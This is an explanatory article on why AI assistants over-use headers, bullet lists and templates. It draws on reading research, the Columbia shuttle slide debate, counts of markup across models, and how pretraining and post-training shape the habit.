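# Unneeded Markdown, Bullet Lists and Templates in AI Answers

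## What counts as imposed formatting in an AI answer?

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude often structure their answers with headers, bullet lists, bold phrases and a summary at the end. Much of the time this helps. Someone assembling a shelf wants numbered steps, and someone choosing between four phones wants a table. But the assistants also use headers and bullets for questions that a sentence or two would answer. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), a preprint on the writing habits of language models, describes a long-running discussion among developers about bullet points in reply to casual questions and bold headings that nobody requested.

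OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for software developers, states that the GPT-6 Astra model "tends to use lists, tables and Markdown to make responses scannable" and supplies a sample instruction for applications that need prose. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on November 17, 2026. Its guide describes it as "more concise and direct by default than earlier models", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. However, a short answer can still contain bullet lists.

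Over-formatting means using headers, lists, bold text or templates that the user did not ask for and that serve the reader less well than prose would. Under-formatting is the opposite error of using prose where a list, table or header would have helped. Formatting is imposed when the model adds it out of habit and neither the request nor the material calls for it.

Both halves of the first definition matter, because an unrequested list may be right for the content. The April 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, includes a user who wants a witty name for a podcast about Las Vegas real estate (OpenAI, 2025). The approved answer is a bulleted list of candidates, each with a line of explanation. The user never mentioned bullets, but they suit candidates that a person will compare and choose among. In another example, the user asks for every week between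 late November 2023 and early May 2024. That makes 23 date ranges, which would be clearly under-formatted as a paragraph.

Whether formatting is a mistake depends on who is reading and what they want to know, so counting symbols can't identify over-formatting. Freeburg counts headings, bullets, bold text and numbered lists per thousand words, which measures only how much a model formats.

### One question, two answers

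Suppose a user asks whether they can reach a 7:30 concert if their flight lands at 6. An assistant might answer like this:

> ### Making a 7:30 concert after a 6:00 landing
>
> - **Leaving the airport:** Allow up to 30 minutes to get off the plane and out of the terminal.
> - **Baggage:** A checked bag can add another 20 to 30 minutes.
> - **Travel:** The ride to the venue depends on distance and traffic.
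> - **Entry:** Allow about 15 minutes for security and finding your seat.
>
> **Summary:** Making the concert may be possible, but it depends on several factors, so plan ahead!

Or like this:

> You'll probably have enough time if you have only hand luggage and the venue is within about 45 minutes of the airport. It gets tight with a checked bag, so I'd try to carry everything on.

The formatted version looks more thorough, and every statement in it is reasonable, but it leaves the user to work out the answer. The header repeats what the user typed, and the summary gives no verdict. The four bullets list quantities without combining them, so the user must subtract 30 minutes and then 15 from the 90 available, find that 45 remain for the ride, and notice that a checked bag would take more than half of that.

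The two sentences give the verdict first, then its conditions. The reader has to check the bag and the distance, and probably knows both already.

Bullets make it easy to leave out the conclusion, because list items need no "if", "so" or "because" between them, and the answer to this question depends on how the items combine. Markup alone doesn't force that omission, and a better list would have opened with "probably" and done the subtraction. If the user had asked what to pack for the trip, the items would not have been connected in this way, and a list would have been the better answer.

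### Four habits that travel together

Complaints about AI formatting usually don't distinguish between visual markup, lists, compulsory summaries or closing offers, and fixed response templates. The formatted concert answer has most of these. Each can occur without the others, and fixing one may not remove the rest.

Visual markup consists of headers, bold and italics. An editor could remove it from the concert answer without changing a word, but the answer would be no clearer about whether the user will make it.

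An answer can still be a list after its bullets are removed, because a list is a way of dividing the material. In its April 2025 edition, OpenAI asks for "a direct answer rather than a list of facts" and gives the example of a question about the capital of France. The faulty reply is ordinary prose with no markup. It places France in Western Europe, praises its history and cuisine, and names Paris only in the last sentence.

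Summaries and closing offers are a fault when an AI adds them whether or not the reader needs them. A summary of a forty-page contract is useful, but a summary of four bullets makes the reader read the same points twice. In one Model Spec example, a user says that an explanation makes sense and thanks the assistant, and the approved reply asks if there is anything else to help with. If the user also says "Talk to you later!", the Model Spec counts almost the same question as a violation, because the user has already left. OpenAI has also tried to reduce one version of this habit in training. Its *Model Release Notes* for March 16, 2026 announce an update to GPT-5.3 Instant with less "teaser-style phrasing", such as endings that start "If you want…".

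A response template is a fixed order of parts, repeated whatever the question. It differs from the other habits in being hard to see in any single answer. One reply with an opening compliment, three considerations, a recap and an offer may be fine, and only after the tenth does the user realise that the shape has nothing to do with what they asked. A template needs no markup either:

> Great question! Several factors affect whether you can make it. First, leaving the airport takes time. Second, traffic can vary. In short, it depends on your situation. Would you like me to plan your route?

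A developer who forbids headers, bullets and bold could still get an answer full of stock phrases and formulaic conclusions. The sample instructions in OpenAI's GPT-6 guide treat layout and wording separately. One is to write in paragraphs and keep lists for information that is "genuinely parallel, sequential, or easier to compare". Another is to avoid stock phrases and concluding statements such as those beginning "In short".

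### Markdown and rendering

Markdown is a plain-text notation that uses keyboard symbols for formatting. John Gruber published it in 2004, after working on it with Aaron Swartz, as a tool for converting text into HTML, the code of web pages. Freeburg notes that it formalised conventions writers already followed. A number sign at the start of a line marks a header, two asterisks on either side of a phrase make it bold, and a hyphen at the start of a line makes a bullet.

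A language model outputs only characters. In the concert answer, the model wrote the large heading as `### Making a 7:30 concert after a 6:00 landing` and put asterisks around the word "Baggage". Rendering is the step in which an application turns those symbols into visible formatting. A chat website normally does this, but an application that sends plain text messages may not, in which case the user sees the number signs and asterisks. A spoken answer can't show the heading in larger type, and a speech program may read the symbols aloud or drop them.

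The model is not shown how its answer will be displayed, so it can rely only on what somebody has put into the conversation and what it can infer from the request. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the document, describes a conversation as a series of messages. The application sets each message's sender role and settings, and the model generates the content. The draft included a setting called "interactive", still under construction at the time, to supply some of the missing information about display. When it was on, which was the default, the model would use Markdown and a chatty style. When it was off, the model would keep formatting to a minimum and return only the requested content.

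By April 2025 the default was Markdown "unless otherwise specified", so a developer whose application displays plain text will probably get Markdown symbols if they forget to say so. OpenAI did provide for speech, where a system message specifies the voice mode. In another example from the same edition, a developer asks for a basic HTML form "with no markdown formatting". The correct reply is only the code, since a program may insert it directly into a file, where "Sure!" and a row of backticks would cause trouble. Without those four words in the request, the good reply is the one with the greeting and the Markdown code block.

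Missing formatting annoys people as well. In *Markdown Formatting Issues with GPT-5*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user advises developers to write some Markdown into their own instructions so that the model will use it too. A sample instruction in the thread tells the model not to use raw HTML because the interface "will only show the tags". These workarounds come from users and are not official OpenAI guidance, but they show that some developers tell the model themselves how its output will be displayed.

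### How an assistant is made

Formatting habits can enter at several points in the making of an assistant.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Many come from sites where people write in Markdown, such as the code-hosting service GitHub, though Freeburg points out that no one has published a precise estimate of Markdown's share. After pretraining, the model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Given the concert query, it might continue with similar queries, as a page from a travel forum would.

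Everything after that is post-training. It usually begins with fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on prompts paired with good replies. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had fine-tuned its models on text laid out as conversations, in which the model plays the assistant. If most of the example replies have headers, the model learns to write replies with headers.

Developers next collect preference data, in which a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. OpenAI intended its Model Spec to guide the researchers and labelers who produce such data. Developers then train a reward model on these records to score answers no one has judged. In reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the judges preferred the bulleted concert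 answer because it looked tidy, an example of format bias, the reward model can learn that preference and pass it on to answers about other subjects.

A developer may also use a rubric reward, a training score computed from written criteria that a grader checks and weights one by one. For the concert question, the criteria could include "gives a direct answer" and "organises the answer clearly".

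The system prompt comes last, after training. It is a set of instructions that a company or developer places before the conversation, and it changes the model's behaviour without altering the model itself. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web and mobile apps use one to supply the current date and encourage habits such as putting code in Markdown. These prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build on the model. The same model can therefore format its answers differently in Anthropic's app and in someone else's, and a user who dislikes the formatting cannot easily tell which stage produced it.

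### Sound rules, applied literally

"Organise the answer clearly" is good advice for an installation guide, a comparison of job offers or a summary of a long report. Applying it literally to the concert question produces the header and the four bullets, because visible divisions are the most obvious evidence of organisation. Graders can quickly confirm that an answer has sections, but they take longer to judge whether the reader needed them, and they may disagree.

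Adding a qualification to a formatting rule helps only so far. In April 2025 OpenAI asked for "well-organized" responses and for formatting used "judiciously", which is right but leaves whoever applies the rule to decide what counts as judicious. Narrower rules have the same problem to a lesser degree. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *System prompts* told Claude not to use lists in casual, empathetic or advice-driven conversations unless the user asked for one. That is surely correct for someone describing a bad week, but it could deny numbered steps to someone who needs advice on which valves to close, and in what order, to shut off a leaking water heater.

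Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they want models to rely more on judgement. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models should "apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". On October 29, 2026, OpenAI removed most of the detailed style guidance from its Model Spec. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a model should adapt its responses to each user's preferences, inferred from the user's comments and context.

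Relying on judgement can also go wrong. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new edition that warns against following instructions "only literally" and against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The passage is about human intent in general, but it applies well to formatting. Either mistake could lead an assistant to turn the concert question into a bulleted travel-planning document. It may be following a rule about organisation too literally, or it may have assumed that the user wanted a plan without saying so.

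thezvi also complains that many of the new edition's examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. The concert question, as asked, is an easy case. Suppose the traveller also has to drop a suitcase at a hotel, collect a ticket from a friend and find out whether the venue admits latecomers, and wants to know if the evening is still feasible. Now there is a sequence with times attached, which a short numbered list would show well, and there is still a yes-or-no question that deserves a plain sentence at the top. A rule for or against lists would get half of that answer wrong.

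## When does prose serve a reader better than a list?

Whether prose or a list works better depends on what the reader has to do with the answer. A cook following a recipe has to find the next step, while someone who asks why a plan failed has to see how one event led to another. A format serves readers well if they reach the right answer with less effort than another format would take. Researchers can test this by asking people to recall a text, answer questions about it or find something in it. They can also ask which version people like, but a reader may like a tidy page and still misunderstand it.

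Readers can look at a list without understanding it. *1 quote, 1 stat, 1 tip & 1 tool for reaching ‘readers’* (2024), by the commercial writing trainer Wylie Communications, repeats two figures from the Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that studies how people use websites. Web visitors read fewer than 20% of the words on a page but look at 70% of the bulleted lists. That is a good reason to put an important item in a list when most of the page will go unread, but the figures don't measure what visitors learned. Adam, Quinn and Edmonds (2007), who tracked people's eyes as they read newspapers and news websites, noted that eye tracking can't measure comprehension or retention, so they gave each participant a separate test story to measure those. A chat answer also differs from a web page because the user has just asked for it and may well read all of it.

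### What goes missing in a list

Suppose a user waters the basil on their windowsill every day and asks why it is wilting. An assistant could explain:

> It's probably wilting because you water it every day. Roots need air, and soggy soil holds very little, so the roots stop taking up water and the leaves dry out even though the pot is wet. The plant will look like it needs water, but more water makes it worse. It's better to wait until the top of the soil is dry before watering again.

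Or it could divide the same material into bullets:

> - **Watering:** Daily watering keeps the soil wet.
> - **Air:** Roots need air to stay healthy.
> - **Leaves:** Wilting leaves are short of water.
> - **Soil:** Check the top of the soil regularly.

Every bullet is true, but a reader of the third could still water the plant again. The prose prevents that mistake by linking the facts. "Because" introduces the cause, "even though" shows that the leaves are dry despite the wet pot, and "but" introduces the warning against more watering.

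The bullets also give the same space and the same bold label to the cause of the trouble and to a routine check of the soil, and no reader would notice if their order changed. The prose gives the cause first, with a "probably" so the user knows how sure the assistant is. It then explains how the watering leaves the soil airless, which makes the roots fail and the leaves dry out.

A careful writer could put the connectives back, starting the second bullet with "Because the soil is wet" and the third with "As a result". Each bullet would then depend on the one above it, so the list would effectively be a paragraph with bullet points added.

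Lists can drop transitions that the reader needs, such as "because", which carries most of the information in the basil answer. Wylie Communications' *When to use a bulleted list* recommends bullets partly because they "eliminate the need for transitions", and many transitions are unnecessary, such as a "furthermore" between two features of a phone. But the same guide tells writers whose article has turned into a list of lists to add stories, examples and exposition.

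Roberto (2013) summarises an article on an industrial conglomerate that had adopted storytelling for its strategic plans. The article argued that bullet points are often generic, fail to clarify causal relationships and leave crucial assumptions unstated. One manager said that a flaw in a narrative plan "glares right out at you", whereas bullets might contain an insight or only a shopping list. This testimony comes from people who had already chosen narrative, so it can't show how often bullets mislead, but it is plausible that bullets hide flaws in this way. If an assistant says that basil is wilting because of daily watering, a user whose soil is bone dry can see that the explanation must be wrong. A list that puts wilting and daily watering in separate bullets makes no claim about the cause, so it gives the user no explanation to check.

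### What reading experiments have measured

Psychologists call headings, overviews, summaries, bold type and similar devices "signals". They emphasise parts of a text or show its structure without adding content. Almost every kind of signal helps people remember the information it points to, but often doesn't change how well they remember the rest of the text.

In *Effects of Organizational Signals on Free Recall of Expository Text*, Lorch and Lorch (1996) report experiments in which 139 college students read a text with or without headings, overviews and summaries, then recalled what they could without prompts. When the text had a simple topic structure, these signals had no effect. When the structure was complex, they changed which parts the students remembered and how they organised what they recalled, but often not how much they recalled. Most chat answers are short and have a simple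 structure, so on this evidence headings would do little to help their readers.

*Effects of headings on text recall and summarization*, by Lorch and Lorch, reports another pair of experiments, in which headings helped readers recall unfamiliar topics but not familiar ones. When readers wrote summaries, a heading had more influence on whether they included a topic if the text discussed it only briefly. A heading can therefore make a briefly discussed point more prominent, which is useful when the point is important, such as a warning about a drug interaction. But an assistant that gives every consideration its own bold label probably makes the trivial ones more prominent too.

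Headings seem to do some of the organising that a practised reader can do unaided. *Effects of Headings on Text Processing Strategies* describes an experiment in which college students read a text on 12 topics. Half were trained to build a mental outline as they read, and half of all the students had headings above every subsection. Those with the training, the headings or both remembered the topics and their organisation better than those with neither. *Understanding How Headings Influence Text Processing*, by Lemarié, Lorch and Péry-Woodley, also lists better memory for a text's organisation as an established effect of headings. In an experiment with 51 university students, headings helped readers understand the texts and judge how well they had understood them, but had no significant effect on memory.

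A writer can also give the structure in a sentence. Lorch, Lemarié and Chen's *Signaling topic structure via headings or preview sentences* compares headings with preview sentences written to communicate the same information about topics and organisation. In an ordinary reply, an assistant can write "There are two reasons, and the second matters more" to prepare the reader for two points and also rank them, which a pair of headings wouldn't do.

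The experiments on lists are more favorable to bullets. In *Using Lists to Improve Text Access*, Seki asked participants to read a list in one of four styles and then recall it. They remembered more when each item stood apart than when the items ran continuously. In a second experiment, with text presented on a computer, readers of the separated list could selectively go back to particular points.

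Five further experiments compared bulleted items with the same items in a paragraph, using health flyers, direct-mail letters and recipes. In three, readers recalled the bulleted items better, although the advantage shrank when the items were of different kinds. In two, readers recalled less of the text around the list. Readers in two experiments rated the bulleted version more highly. A list can therefore please readers and help them remember its items while drawing their attention away from the surrounding sentences, which is a problem if one of those sentences contains the conclusion.

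None of this research directly tests what happened to the basil answer. The researchers added or removed headings, or rearranged items that already formed a series. They didn't delete the connectives from a causal explanation and measure what readers then believed. The case that bullets damage reasoning relies more on argument and examples from working life, including a famous one.

### The Columbia slide

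In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's external fuel tank during the climb to orbit and struck the wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers assessed the possible damage and briefed NASA with slides from the contractor Boeing. Columbia broke up on its return in February, and all seven crew members died. Edward Tufte, a Yale specialist in presenting information, analyzed one of those slides, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board included his analysis in its report.

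The slide's title began "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism". A busy manager might take this to mean that the shuttle's protective tiles were probably safe. Tufte noted that "conservatism" referred to the choice of test models, not to the predicted damage. Below the title, the slide arranged 11 simple sentences on several levels of bullets. According to one of the higher bullets, Crater, the model the engineers used to estimate damage, had overpredicted penetration of the tile coating.

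The last line, indented beneath another bullet, undermined all this. The foam had an estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches, while the pieces in the tests had a volume of 3 cubic inches. The estimate was 640 times larger than anything in the data behind the model, though later analysis reduced the ratio to 400. Tufte suggested that a better title would have announced the "irrelevance" of the two models. He also counted five uses of "significant" and "significantly", with meanings that ranged from a detectable effect in a test to damage that would kill everyone aboard.

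In connected prose, the argument might have read: Crater overestimated the damage in tests, but those tests used tiny pieces of foam and this piece may have been 640 times larger, so they can't show that the tiles are intact. Prose makes the writer supply the "but" and the "so", which gives both writer and reader a better chance of noticing the problem.

The Board described the widespread use of slides instead of technical papers as an example of NASA's poor technical communication. Tufte (2003) went further in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board*, a discussion on his website, where he called PowerPoint "inherently defective" and recommended abandoning it. He answered the objection that PowerPoint is only a tool by saying that some tools are worse than others, and that a defect in the software was more likely to explain so many poor presentations than the stupidity of nearly everyone who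 used it.

*Five Experts Dispute Edward Tufte on PowerPoint*, by Atkinson, collects objections from five specialists, including Don Norman, a design writer and co-founder of the Nielsen Norman Group. Norman also made his case in *In Defense of PowerPoint*, which includes a note that Microsoft was one of his clients. He agreed that the slide was very bad, but he thought it reflected a mistake that had already been made. In his view, the experts who wrote the slide had already decided that serious damage was unlikely, and they put the difference in size in small type because they thought it unimportant.

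This is a strong reply, but the Board's report also contains evidence against it. In a passage that Tufte quotes, the Board says the engineers reported the Crater analysis as incomplete and uncertain, while the manager who heard their briefing took it to be rigorous. The Board added that the headings, arrangement and size of the bullets highlighted what management already believed. If that is right, the engineers had doubts that the slide failed to convey. The remaining doubts disappeared when the manager condensed the briefing into an informal spoken summary, which suggests that compression did at least as much harm as the bullets.

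Norman also objected that Tufte had confused listeners with readers. Norman wanted less on the slide because an audience can't absorb a dense page while somebody is talking, but he wanted readers to have enough background to reanalyse the material for themselves. Tufte's notes mention that the Columbia slides also circulated as email attachments, where no speaker could explain them. A typed answer from an AI assistant has no speaker either, so even if bullets help in a talk, nobody can tell the reader of the basil list how the third item relates to the first.

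People who commented on Tufte's site argued that muddled thinking would have been just as muddled in a word processor. One of them, David Glover, rewrote the slide as three bullets. He wrote that the tests used small pieces of foam, that the piece that struck Columbia was 10 to 20 times larger, and that "We don't know how much damage this could cause." His size estimate was far too low, but his version is clearer than the original because he worked out the conclusion before writing it down, which people can also do when they use bullets.

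Another commenter asked for independent evidence comparing PowerPoint with other methods. Tufte answered that the experience of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board was "a fairly clean test". It was not, because no comparable group of managers had received the same analysis as a written report, and much else had gone wrong. The Board also found that managers had refused the engineers' request for images of the shuttle, and that a 40-minute damage briefing had shrunk to a three-minute item at the management meeting.

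Tufte's later writing suggests a narrower claim, that an organisation can reason soundly even when its slides hide the reasoning. In *PowerPoint Does Rocket Science and Better Techniques for Technical Reports*, Tufte reviewed NASA's slides for the July 2006 launch of the shuttle Discovery and complained of bullets that "show effects without causes, actions without actors". Yet he judged from other public documents that NASA's decision to launch was reasonable, and wrote that he would have voted for it. People who see only the slides can't tell whether the reasoning behind them is sound.

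### Steps, comparisons and readers who scan

Lists are better than prose for much of what people ask an assistant, most clearly for instructions. A university accessibility page, UCF's *Why Use Lists?*, shows the same recipe as a paragraph and as a numbered list. The paragraph needs "first" and "next" to keep the steps apart. Numbers do this better because a cook can look for step 4. Technical writers also use lists to show steps in order. Macmillan's *Writing Clear, Informative Lists* gives the example of a four-stroke petrol engine, with its sequence of intake, compression, ignition and exhaust.

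Lists and tables are also better than prose for comparing options and looking things up. Someone choosing between four phones on price and battery life has eight values to keep apart, and would have to search a paragraph for each one. A table puts each value where the reader expects it. The same goes for anything people consult more than once, such as keyboard shortcuts or opening hours, because they return for one item and don't want to reread the rest.

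Some readers will give up on prose before they reach its argument. *Display Content Clearly on the Page*, from the US government's disease-prevention office (ODPHP), warns that web users with limited literacy skills may skip dense "walls" of text, long sentences and paragraphs of more than three lines, however important the content. It recommends short paragraphs and short lists. Seki's second experiment suggests that lists let readers return to one item without rereading everything before it, which may help people who easily lose their place, perhaps because of dyslexia or an attention disorder.

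This is a serious objection to any general rule that prefers prose, though it doesn't justify the basil bullets. A struggling reader would find them easy to look at but would still have to reconstruct the explanation. Short sentences in short paragraphs would make the page less daunting and keep the "because". For longer material, Macmillan's textbook describes a "paragraph list", where each bulleted or numbered item is a full paragraph. The reader can see the structure at a glance, and each item has room for its reasoning.

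Northern Illinois University's *Using Bulleted and Numbered Lists* recommends lists for directing people's attention to key details. This works when the list stands out from ordinary text. If the whole answer is in bullets, the key details don't stand out, and the reader has to work out which ones they are.

### Is the content a set of items or a line of reasoning?

Almost all of this evidence is about textbooks, leaflets, web pages and slides. Studies of formatting in AI answers have mostly tested which version people or automated judges prefer. There seem to be few experiments, even from 2025 and 2026, that change only the format of an AI answer and measure what readers understood or how much they trusted it.

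Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show half of the participants the prose about basil and the other half the bullets, then ask everyone what they would do with the plant next and how confident they were. It would be worrying if one format made people more confident without improving their choices. Until somebody runs it, anyone giving advice about AI answers has to extrapolate from older research on other kinds of text.

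The older research does support a practical test. Illinois State University's guide to accessible documents explains that the first and last points of an unordered list could trade places without affecting its clarity. Ingredients, things to pack for a trip and candidate names for a podcast all pass this test. They are parallel, meaning that each item is the same kind of thing and answers the same question. Steps are also parallel, since each one is an action, but they fail the test because their order matters. The only link a reader needs between them is "then", which numbering supplies.

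Writers should apply the test to the material before they write bullets. The four bullets about basil could go in any order only because the writer had already removed what connected them. It helps to say the points aloud with "because", "so" or "although" between them. If the answer depends on one of those words, the points it joins belong in the same sentence, or at least the same paragraph.

Many requests contain both kinds of content, and the answer can then use both formats. The concert question became one of these once the traveller also had a suitcase to drop off and a ticket to collect.

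The wording of a question doesn't always show whether the answer should be prose or a list. A "why" question usually calls for reasoning, but Macmillan's example of good material for a list is three physical conditions that frequently lead to adult-onset diabetes. If each condition can contribute on its own, they are parallel items, and a patient checking which ones apply to them will want a list. If the patient then asks how one condition leads to diabetes, the answer is a chain of causes and should be in prose.

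## How often do models format unasked, and what do they learn before any reward?

Counts of unrequested markup show how often models add it and how much that varies between models, but not whether the formatting helped anyone. Counts from models that haven't yet been through post-training also help show how much of the habit comes from pretraining text.

### Essays from twelve models

Freeburg asked twelve models from five companies to write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics, using two versions of the request and no system prompt. One version didn't mention format. The other told the model to write "in flowing prose paragraphs only", without headers, bullets, bold text or lists. The models wrote about 240,000 words in all. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote only three essays for each version because Google limited how often Freeburg could query it.

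The table gives counts per 1,000 words. "Markup" covers headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists. The table also includes em dashes because Freeburg thinks they have the same origin as markup.

| Model | Markup, no instruction | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, told to write prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.15 | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6.03 | 4.16 | 4.23 |
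| GPT-4o | 5.38 | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 5.36 | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.91 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.47 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.06 | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.00 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Five models used more than five pieces of markup per 1,000 words, and the other seven used fewer than two. All five are older models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while the newest model tested from each company used little or none. At GPT-4.1's rate, a 1,000-word essay would have a title and about five section headings, which many readers wouldn't mind.

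When told to write prose, eleven of the models used no markup, and Claude Haiku 3.5 used 0.9 pieces per 1,000 words. The models that otherwise used a lot of markup could evidently write a plain essay, so their headings were a default.

These figures come from a single independent author and only ten essays per model in each condition, and individual essays varied a lot. All five companies have since released newer models. People expect essays to be in paragraphs, so the same models may well use more markup when answering ordinary questions. GPT-5.4's zero doesn't mean that OpenAI had got rid of the habit, since OpenAI's own guide says that the later GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists and tables.

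### Open-ended questions

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used questions closer to what people type into a chat window. They took 300 questions, including "Show me a joke?" and "Is being a game QA tester a good job?", from a collection based on real conversations with AI. They removed any request for a particular style or format, so any formatting in the answers was unasked. Eighteen models answered each question many times. After the researchers discarded faulty answers, 279 questions had at least 30 answers from every model.

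To find out how similar the models are, the researchers measured how often each feature appeared in only one answer of a pair. They used an AI classifier to detect formulaic openings such as "That's a great question" and closings such as "I hope this helps".

| Feature | Same model, same question | Different models, same question | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 8.0% | 40.4% | 50.7% |
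| Lists | 7.2% | 16.1% | 36.8% |
| Bold or italics | 7.3% | 23.5% | 32.7% |
| Formulaic opening | 6.8% | 32.4% | 35.7% |
| Formulaic closing | 10.0% | 30.4% | 32.7% |

These are rates of disagreement, but the last column also gives a rough idea of how common headers were. If a share *p* of all answers have a header, two answers picked at random will differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which reaches its maximum of 50% only when *p* is one half. Of the 10,000 random pairs the researchers sampled, 50.7% differed, which is within sampling error of that maximum. So about half of the answers must have had a header.

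The same calculation is less useful for lists, because a disagreement rate of 36.8% could mean that either about 24% or about 76% of the answers contained a list. The higher figure seems more likely, since answers with headers often have lists too.

Half of the answers had headers, which is a lot for a set of questions that includes jokes, nicknames and opinions. However, the set also includes questions about how to build a website or carry out a literature review, where headers may be useful. Qiu and colleagues compare the six types of question for meaning and wording but don't give separate rates of headers or lists for each type. Freeburg tested only essays. Neither study reports how often a model puts headers on a reply to a casual message, the rate that would matter most to people who complain about the habit.

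Whether a user gets headers depends heavily on the model, not just on the question. The first two columns compare pairs of answers to the same question. One answer had headers and the other didn't in 40% of pairs from different models, but in only 8% of pairs from the same model.

The question matters more for lists. Different models answering the same question disagreed about using them less than half as often as random pairs did, so the choice seems to depend partly on the question. This doesn't show that the lists helped, since different models can add unneeded lists to the same questions. Formulaic openings and closings hardly depended on the question. Two models answering the same question disagreed about them almost as often as random pairs did.

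Fifteen of the eighteen models came from five families, with one release per family each year from 2024 to 2026. Over that time, disagreement between models about whether to use a list fell by about 40%, while disagreement about formulaic closings rose by 169%. The models could have converged on lists by all using more of them or by all using fewer. Most of the eighteen models were small, so the largest commercial systems may behave differently, and all the questions were in English.

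### Are em dashes leftover Markdown?

Freeburg traces all this formatting to pretraining. On this account, models learn from text full of Markdown, where hyphens start list items and rows of dashes separate sections, so they come to treat a dash as a boundary between units of meaning. Post-training then strengthens or weakens this tendency. When a user forbids markup, headers and bullets disappear, but em dashes remain because they are also ordinary punctuation. Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash is not a Markdown symbol.

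The main evidence is that GPT-4.1, when told to write prose, dropped all markup but still used 9.10 em dashes per 1,000 words, down from 10.62. That instruction didn't mention em dashes, so Freeburg added "Do not use em dashes" in a second test on four models. GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 1.57, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 used none.

This shows that em dashes are hard to remove from some models, but it doesn't show where they came from. Claude Opus 4.6 used nine em dashes per 1,000 words and less than one piece of markup, while GPT-4o Mini used four em dashes and six pieces of markup. If em dashes and markup had a common source, we might expect models that use a lot of one to use a lot of the other. Claude Opus 4.6 also lost 98% of its em dashes when told to avoid markup, which counts against the idea that such an instruction doesn't affect them.

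Freeburg discusses other explanations for models' em dashes. The writer Sean Goedecke has suggested that models picked them up from digitised nineteenth-century books. Em dashes may also make prose sound educated, which people who rate answers reward. A third view is that raters' preferences alone explain the em dashes and Markdown is irrelevant. Freeburg replies that all of these causes could operate together, and that other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, don't persist in the same way when models are told to avoid them. But the study counted only em dashes and markup, not semicolons.

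The theory is also hard to disprove, as Freeburg admits, because any frequency of em dashes can be explained by post-training having amplified or suppressed the tendency. A better test would need models trained on text with little Markdown, such as books or transcripts of speech. Em dashes also aren't reliable evidence that a model wrote a text. In eight published essays by people, their frequency ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 per 1,000 words, a range that includes every model in the table that used any.

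### Markdown in pretraining text

The first step in this account, that the training text is full of Markdown, is easier to check. The original argument was that, when selecting high-quality text, developers favour sites that use Markdown. Freeburg (2026) concedes in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that the earlier paper asserted this without measuring it.

Markdown used on a website may not reach a model, because developers convert web pages into text before training and some converters discard the structure. The developers of C4, a widely used collection of web text, kept only lines that ended in punctuation such as a full stop, which removed the headings. Many collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. According to *SWEb* (2024), which describes a collection of Scandinavian-language text, the plain-text version of that archive has no headers, tables or bullet lists.

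Other converters add Markdown. The compiler of Books3, a large collection of books, used a program whose default output was Markdown, so even novels could end up with number signs before their chapter titles. The developers of SWEb went back to the original web pages and converted them to Markdown because they thought a model could learn from the structure. *AICC* (2025) describes a newer web collection whose processing also puts number signs before titles. Developers have a good reason to do this, since, as Freeburg notes, models trained on text that keeps its structure tend to do better on standard tests.

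Freeburg compared thirteen public text collections by dividing each into long windows of equal length, such as 8,192 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), and calculating the share of windows with no structural markup. That share was 89% in C4 but only 15% in a part of Dolma 3 that software had converted from PDFs. The measure leaves out documents shorter than a window, so the C4 figure describes only its unusually long pages. Even so, "saturated with Markdown" would be a fair description of the PDFs but not of C4, and it isn't clear which is closer to the training text of a commercial model.

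Base models, which have had no post-training, seem to continue in whatever format they are given, even if they have seen a lot of Markdown. When Freeburg gave them prose with every heading removed, they didn't put headings back. They also used no more markup than human authors did in comparable text.

In a test of five small base models, removing a heading made the prose after it harder for the models to predict, but changing the heading's notation made no difference. For example, "CHAPTER 1. Loomings." in *Moby-Dick* marks a new chapter with or without a number sign in front. If models learn that a heading marks a new section, regardless of the symbol used, that would help explain why an answer can stay divided into sections even when the model follows an instruction to leave out Markdown.

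### Before and after post-training

Freeburg's March paper also compares the base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics. The base version produced 28 pieces of markup in 8,186 words, or 3.4 per 1,000. The post-trained version produced 5 in 9,241 words, or 0.5 per 1,000. In this case post-training seems to have reduced formatting, which counts against the common claim that it always adds some.

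Freeburg concludes that whether post-training increases or decreases markup depends on the company. That is reasonable, but the study measured a change in only one direction. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the base versions of their models, so outsiders can't tell whether post-training made GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4 use more markup.

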